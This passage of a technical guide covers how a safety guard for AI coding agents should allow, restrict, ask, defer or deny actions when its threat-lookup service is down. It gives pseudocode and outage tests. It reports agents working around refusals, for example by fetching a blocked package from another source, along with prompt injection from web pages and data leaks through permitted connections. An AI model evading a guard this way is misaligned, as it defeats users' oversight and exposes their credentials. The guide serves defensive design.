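| Defer until the lookup works | 0.002 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.2 | The delay |
| Restrict | 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 | Whatever the limits prevent |

Deferring is better than denying as long as the delay does less than 80% of the harm of a wrongful denial. A ten-minute outage will usually meet that condition, but a day-long outage before a deadline may not.

Here, asking the user is worse than denying the action. Asking would be better only if the user rejected more than half of the malicious packages, and paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected just 13.6% of dangerous commands. A check that unreliable can't replace a lookup that detects 90% of malicious packages.

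### The response table

The response then depends on whether the user can undo the action and whether the guard's decision relies on reputation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact. During an outage, reliance on reputation is a more useful second dimension than impact because it identifies the actions for which the guard has lost important evidence.

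| | Does not depend on reputation | Depends on a lookup that failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can undo it** | Allow | Restrict |
| **The user cannot undo it** | Ask | Defer, or deny if it cannot wait |

The responses in the middle column are the same as when the network works. A few rules take priority over the table:

- If a local rule or a confirmed threat in the local copy calls for denial, the guard denies the action.
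- If the guard can't enforce the limits that "restrict" requires, it defers the action.
- If it needs to ask but no user is present, it also defers.

Whether the user can undo an action depends on its consequences. A user can uninstall a package in seconds, but its code may already have copied their passwords. Developers can usually undo an edit to a project file because their version control keeps earlier versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason to let the agent edit files inside the project folder without review.

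Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately and may have counted some package installations as reversible, so a cautious guard would probably treat a larger share of calls as irreversible.

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, the documentation of a small project that authorises agents' actions, sets out a stricter policy. When a component it needs is unavailable, AegisAgent denies every action that changes something or carries a high risk, and allows low-risk reads only in some cases. This is sensible when the part that makes the decisions has failed, because nothing else can check the action. If only a reputation lookup has failed, the same policy would stop a coding agent from editing files even though its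 local rules can still check the edits.

AegisAgent also checks where an instruction came from. It denies changes prompted by untrusted outside content and requires approval if the origin is unknown. A guard could use the same information to adjust the table. For example, a link in a stranger's email is more likely to be harmful than one the user typed, so the guard could defer the emailed link and only restrict the typed one.

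### The five example actions in a partial outage

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Does it depend on reputation? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the home directory | No, unless there is a backup | No | Deny |
| B: fetch the phishing page | Yes, if the agent only reads it | Yes | Restrict |
| C: install the lookalike package | No, once its code has run | Yes | Defer |
| D: upload the credentials | No | No | Deny if a local rule recognises them, otherwise ask |
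| E: run the project's tests | Usually | No | Allow |

The outage makes no difference for the **deletion (A)** and the **test run (E)**. Users can also add a deny rule for the deletion to the host's permission settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces deny rules in every permission mode, so the rule would still apply if the guard had crashed.

The **phishing page (B)** is most harmful when somebody enters a password. The guard can let the agent read the page as plain text, without using saved logins or submitting forms. The page could still contain injected instructions, so the guard should treat the agent's next actions as influenced by untrusted content. If the address matches a shortened hash on the downloaded threat list, the guard should ask for approval before allowing the read.

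The **lookalike package (C)** is two hours old. If the guard can still reach the public registry, a seven-day minimum age would stop the package despite the outage. A month-old package would pass the age check and need only the reputation lookup. The guard can allow packages from the last lockfile that a person approved. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar exception for packages already listed in the project's manifest. But an agent can edit a manifest, so the approved lockfile is safer to rely on.

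The outage matters for the **upload of credentials (D)** only if the guard has also lost access to a remote model judge. The guard should then show the user which file would be uploaded and where it would go.

In a total outage, actions B and D would fail anyway, and C could succeed only from a copy already on the machine.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below puts these decisions in order. BAD and CLEAN are answers from a completed check, and UNKNOWN means the guard has no answer. The function `strictest` picks the most cautious response. From least to most cautious, the responses are allow, restrict, ask, defer and deny.

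```
decide(call):
    local   = local_rules(call)
    results = look_up(every artifact in call), in parallel

    if local is DENY or any result is BAD:
        response = DENY
    else if any result is UNKNOWN:
        response = strictest(local, response_table(call))
        if the local copy has an unconfirmed match:
            response = strictest(response, ASK)
    else:
        response = local

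    if response is ASK and no user is present:
        response = DEFER
    if response is DEFER:
        add call to the waiting list
    log(call, results, response, age of local copy)
    return response

look_up(artifact):
    if service_healthy:
        repeat at most 2 times:
            answer = query(artifact), time limit 1 second
            if answer is valid: return BAD or CLEAN
            if retrying cannot help: leave the loop
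            pause for a quarter of a second
        service_healthy = false
        notify the user once
    return search_local_copy(artifact)    # BAD, CLEAN or UNKNOWN

every 30 seconds:
    query a known-bad and a known-clean test entry
    if either answer is wrong or missing:
        service_healthy = false
        notify the user, unless already notified
    else if the service was down and this is
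            the third correct round in a row:
        service_healthy = true
        recheck()

recheck():
    for each logged artifact with result UNKNOWN:
        if look_up(artifact) is BAD and the action ran:
            warn the user
    for each call on the waiting list:
        if the agent still needs it: decide(call)
```

**Health check.** The regular query has to include an entry that the service should report as dangerous, because testing only the connection would miss a server that has lost its data. Such a server can still accept connections and may return "no threat found" for everything.

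**Time limit and retries.** With these settings, the guard spends at most about 2.5 seconds on each lookup. If an agent made 200 lookups one after another during an outage, the waits could add up to more than eight minutes. The guard therefore records that the service is down and goes straight to the local copy until the health check succeeds. The one-second limit is only an example. A designer should measure the service's normal response times and set the limit above nearly all of them.

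If an access key has expired or the daily quota is used up, the guard should skip the retry and tell the user the cause.

When the guard relies on a local copy, it returns BAD for a confirmed threat. It returns CLEAN only for an approval that is still valid, such as the hash of an approved file. If an item is merely absent from a list of threats, the guard returns UNKNOWN. The log records the copy's age so that investigators can tell how current the guard's information was.

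Once the service returns, the guard should evaluate each deferred action again before running it, because the user may have changed the files or may no longer want the action. AegisAgent handles a similar problem by tying each human approval to a hash of the exact action, letting the agent use it only once, and making it expire. Approvals given during an outage should have the same limits.

If a later lookup shows that a completed action was dangerous, the guard can't undo the action, but it can tell the user which passwords and keys the action could have reached, so that the user can replace them.

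The guard should also extract links and package names from any script the agent writes while the service is down, and block the script until it has checked them. It should defer the creation of any scheduled job that would run such a script.

### The cost of stopping work

The usual objection to failing closed is that an outage would stop the agent. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and problems with the user's own connection or firewall add to that downtime.

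However, the response table stops only some of the agent's actions. An agent that worked around the clock and made 100 tool calls an hour would make about 880 calls during those 8.8 hours. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, the guard would need to question or hold about seven calls over the year. The true number could be several times higher, depending on how many packages the agent installs and whether the guard counts installs as irreversible, but most of the agent's work could still continue.

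A wrongful stop also carries the risk that a frustrated user will disable the guard, as Fokou points out. This is a good reason to set *D* higher than the few minutes lost to a single delay.

On the other hand, an agent can often recover from a denial by itself. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a denial and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false positive usually leads to one retry. That reduces *D* and makes failing closed less disruptive.

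Claude Code hands control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available. This limit is sensible for an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, but during an outage three harmless package installations could trigger it. A guard should therefore count denials caused by failed checks separately.

The agent may also try to get around the denial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents look for other paths after a refusal. For example, an agent that can't install a package from the registry might download the same code from elsewhere. The denial message should explain that the check is temporarily unavailable and tell the agent to continue with other work. The guard must still check whatever the agent tries next, since the agent may ignore the message.

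### Approval fatigue

A guard could ask the user about every unknown result instead of stopping work, but this risks **approval fatigue**, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many.

Claude Code users accept more than 90% of permission prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment testers rejected fewer of the planted dangerous commands as sessions got longer.

Users also change their settings to avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched to the mode that skips nearly all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A burst of prompts during an outage could therefore lead a user to create a broad exception that still weakens the guard after the service returns. Outage prompts should not offer a permanent exception.

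*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which users were more careful. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

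| How the agent asked for permission | Average number of prompts | Share of excessive actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| When a model flagged the action | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| According to rules the user had set | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants rejected between 33% and 60% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The two results are hard to compare because a participant might reasonably want the lounge pass, while nobody should want a destructive command. In the package example, asking was better than denying only if users rejected more than half of the dangerous actions. Two of Yan's three designs would narrowly exceed that threshold, before accounting for the burden of interrupting users.

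Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. That seems to contradict the fatigue explanation, but participants spent only about two minutes on permissions, which may be too short for fatigue to develop.

Letting users choose the outage policy in advance might not help much either. Yan's participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most users would probably put off the decision until an outage happens, so the guard needs good default responses.

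Turan modelled what happens when a reviewer becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. In the model, asking about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about only some. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test it on people. But it reveals a gap in the cost formula, which treats each action separately even though every question uses attention the user may need for a later one.

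A guard should therefore limit how many questions it asks the user, for example to five per outage, and defer the remaining actions. When the service returns, the guard can decide most of these without the user and show any that are still doubtful in one list. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that request approval for a whole plan instead of each step. Since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests, they might read a list more carefully too, although nobody seems to have tested this for outages.

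*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. For the lookalike package, a useful prompt would be: "The package check is unavailable. This package is two hours old. If it is malicious, uninstalling it will not protect passwords it has already copied." The default button should be "Wait".

Failing open has its own weakness, because anyone who can interrupt the reputation service can then choose the guard's weaker mode.

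### Telling the user about reduced protection

Users need to know about an outage even if the guard never prompts them. One notice at the start and one at the end are enough, with an indicator that stays visible in between. Claude Code shows the current permission mode in its status bar, and a guard could use a similar place for "Link and package checks unavailable since 14:10". The notice should also show that the local rules still work. Otherwise some users might assume they have no protection and stop, while others might assume nothing has changed.

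When a guard stops an action, it should give the specific reason. AegisAgent uses different messages for an unreachable server, an expired approval and a full audit log. A guard should likewise distinguish "this package is malicious" from "nobody could check this package". If users see the same warning for both, they may get used to dismissing it when the package is harmless and then ignore it when the package is malicious.

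### Limits that need no lookup

A lookup reduces *p*, the chance that the action is harmful, while a **sandbox** reduces *H*, the amount of harm, by limiting which files and network addresses a program can reach. In the package example, a sandbox that cut the harm from 1,000 to 100 would raise the threshold from 0.1% to about 1%. The package has a 0.2% chance of being malicious, so it could then run during the outage.

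The benefit depends on what the sandbox contains. If the user's access keys are inside it, a malicious package can still read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that automatically approving actions in a sandbox limits the risk only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

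A **network allowlist** limits a program to certain addresses, such as the package registry and the project's own servers. It would stop the agent from opening the phishing page (B), even if nobody had reported the page, because the page is not on the list. It would also stop the upload of credentials (D) unless the file host was on the list. Yang gives the example of an agent that leaks a customer database through a connection its sandbox permits. The list should therefore be as short as the task allows and include general-purpose file hosts only if the agent needs them.

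An allowlist is less suitable for an agent that does research on the open web, because nobody can list in advance the pages it will need. Such an agent could run in a separate sandbox with no credentials or private files.

A guard can also make some actions reversible by copying a folder before the agent deletes it or by saving the project's current state in version control. This works well for deletions and edits, but it can't undo sending a password off the machine.

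### Testing degraded mode

Most of the code for handling outages runs only when something has failed, so its bugs won't show up in ordinary use. The only reliable way to find them is to switch services off deliberately.

The tests should take place on a disposable machine with harmless substitutes for the dangerous actions. A tester can use a made-up command that the guard treats as destructive, a test page, a harmless package on a private registry and a file of fake credentials. Each fault then has an expected result:

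| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Firewall blocks only the reputation service | The responses in the table of example actions |
| Service accepts the connection but never replies | The same responses, within the time limit |
| Service returns an error or unreadable text | The same responses, with UNKNOWN in the log |
| Service answers "no threat found" to everything | The health check fails on its known-bad entry |
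| Access key has expired | No repeated retries, and a notice that names the key |
| Service goes up and down every few seconds | One notice, not dozens |
| Machine has no network at all | Deletion denied, tests allowed, cached package deferred |
| Service returns | The guard re-checks unknown artifacts and deferred actions |
| The guard itself stops | The host allows or denies actions as its settings specify |

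For each fault, the tester should record the response, the delay, the notice and the log entry. A guard can give the right response and still fail the test, for example if it logs an unknown result as clean. The test should also include many ordinary actions, so the tester can count how often the guard interrupts harmless work.

A written policy may not be fully tested. AegisAgent's guide claims that a test supports every row of its failure table, and it names tests for network errors, expired approvals and several other cases. It names none for a full audit log or an unreadable policy file, which are also in the table.

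Tests for timing faults need repeated runs because the faults may appear only occasionally. A guard that handles 100 simulated timeouts correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

Developers should repeat the tests after every update to the guard or the host. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code 2.1.302 changed the permission mode in which some unattended runs start. Such a change can affect what happens after a guard fails, even if the guard's own code is unchanged. A company can also warn its staff and then block the reputation service for ten minutes during a normal working day. Afterward, it can check how many people noticed the indicator and how many approved an action they should have left waiting.
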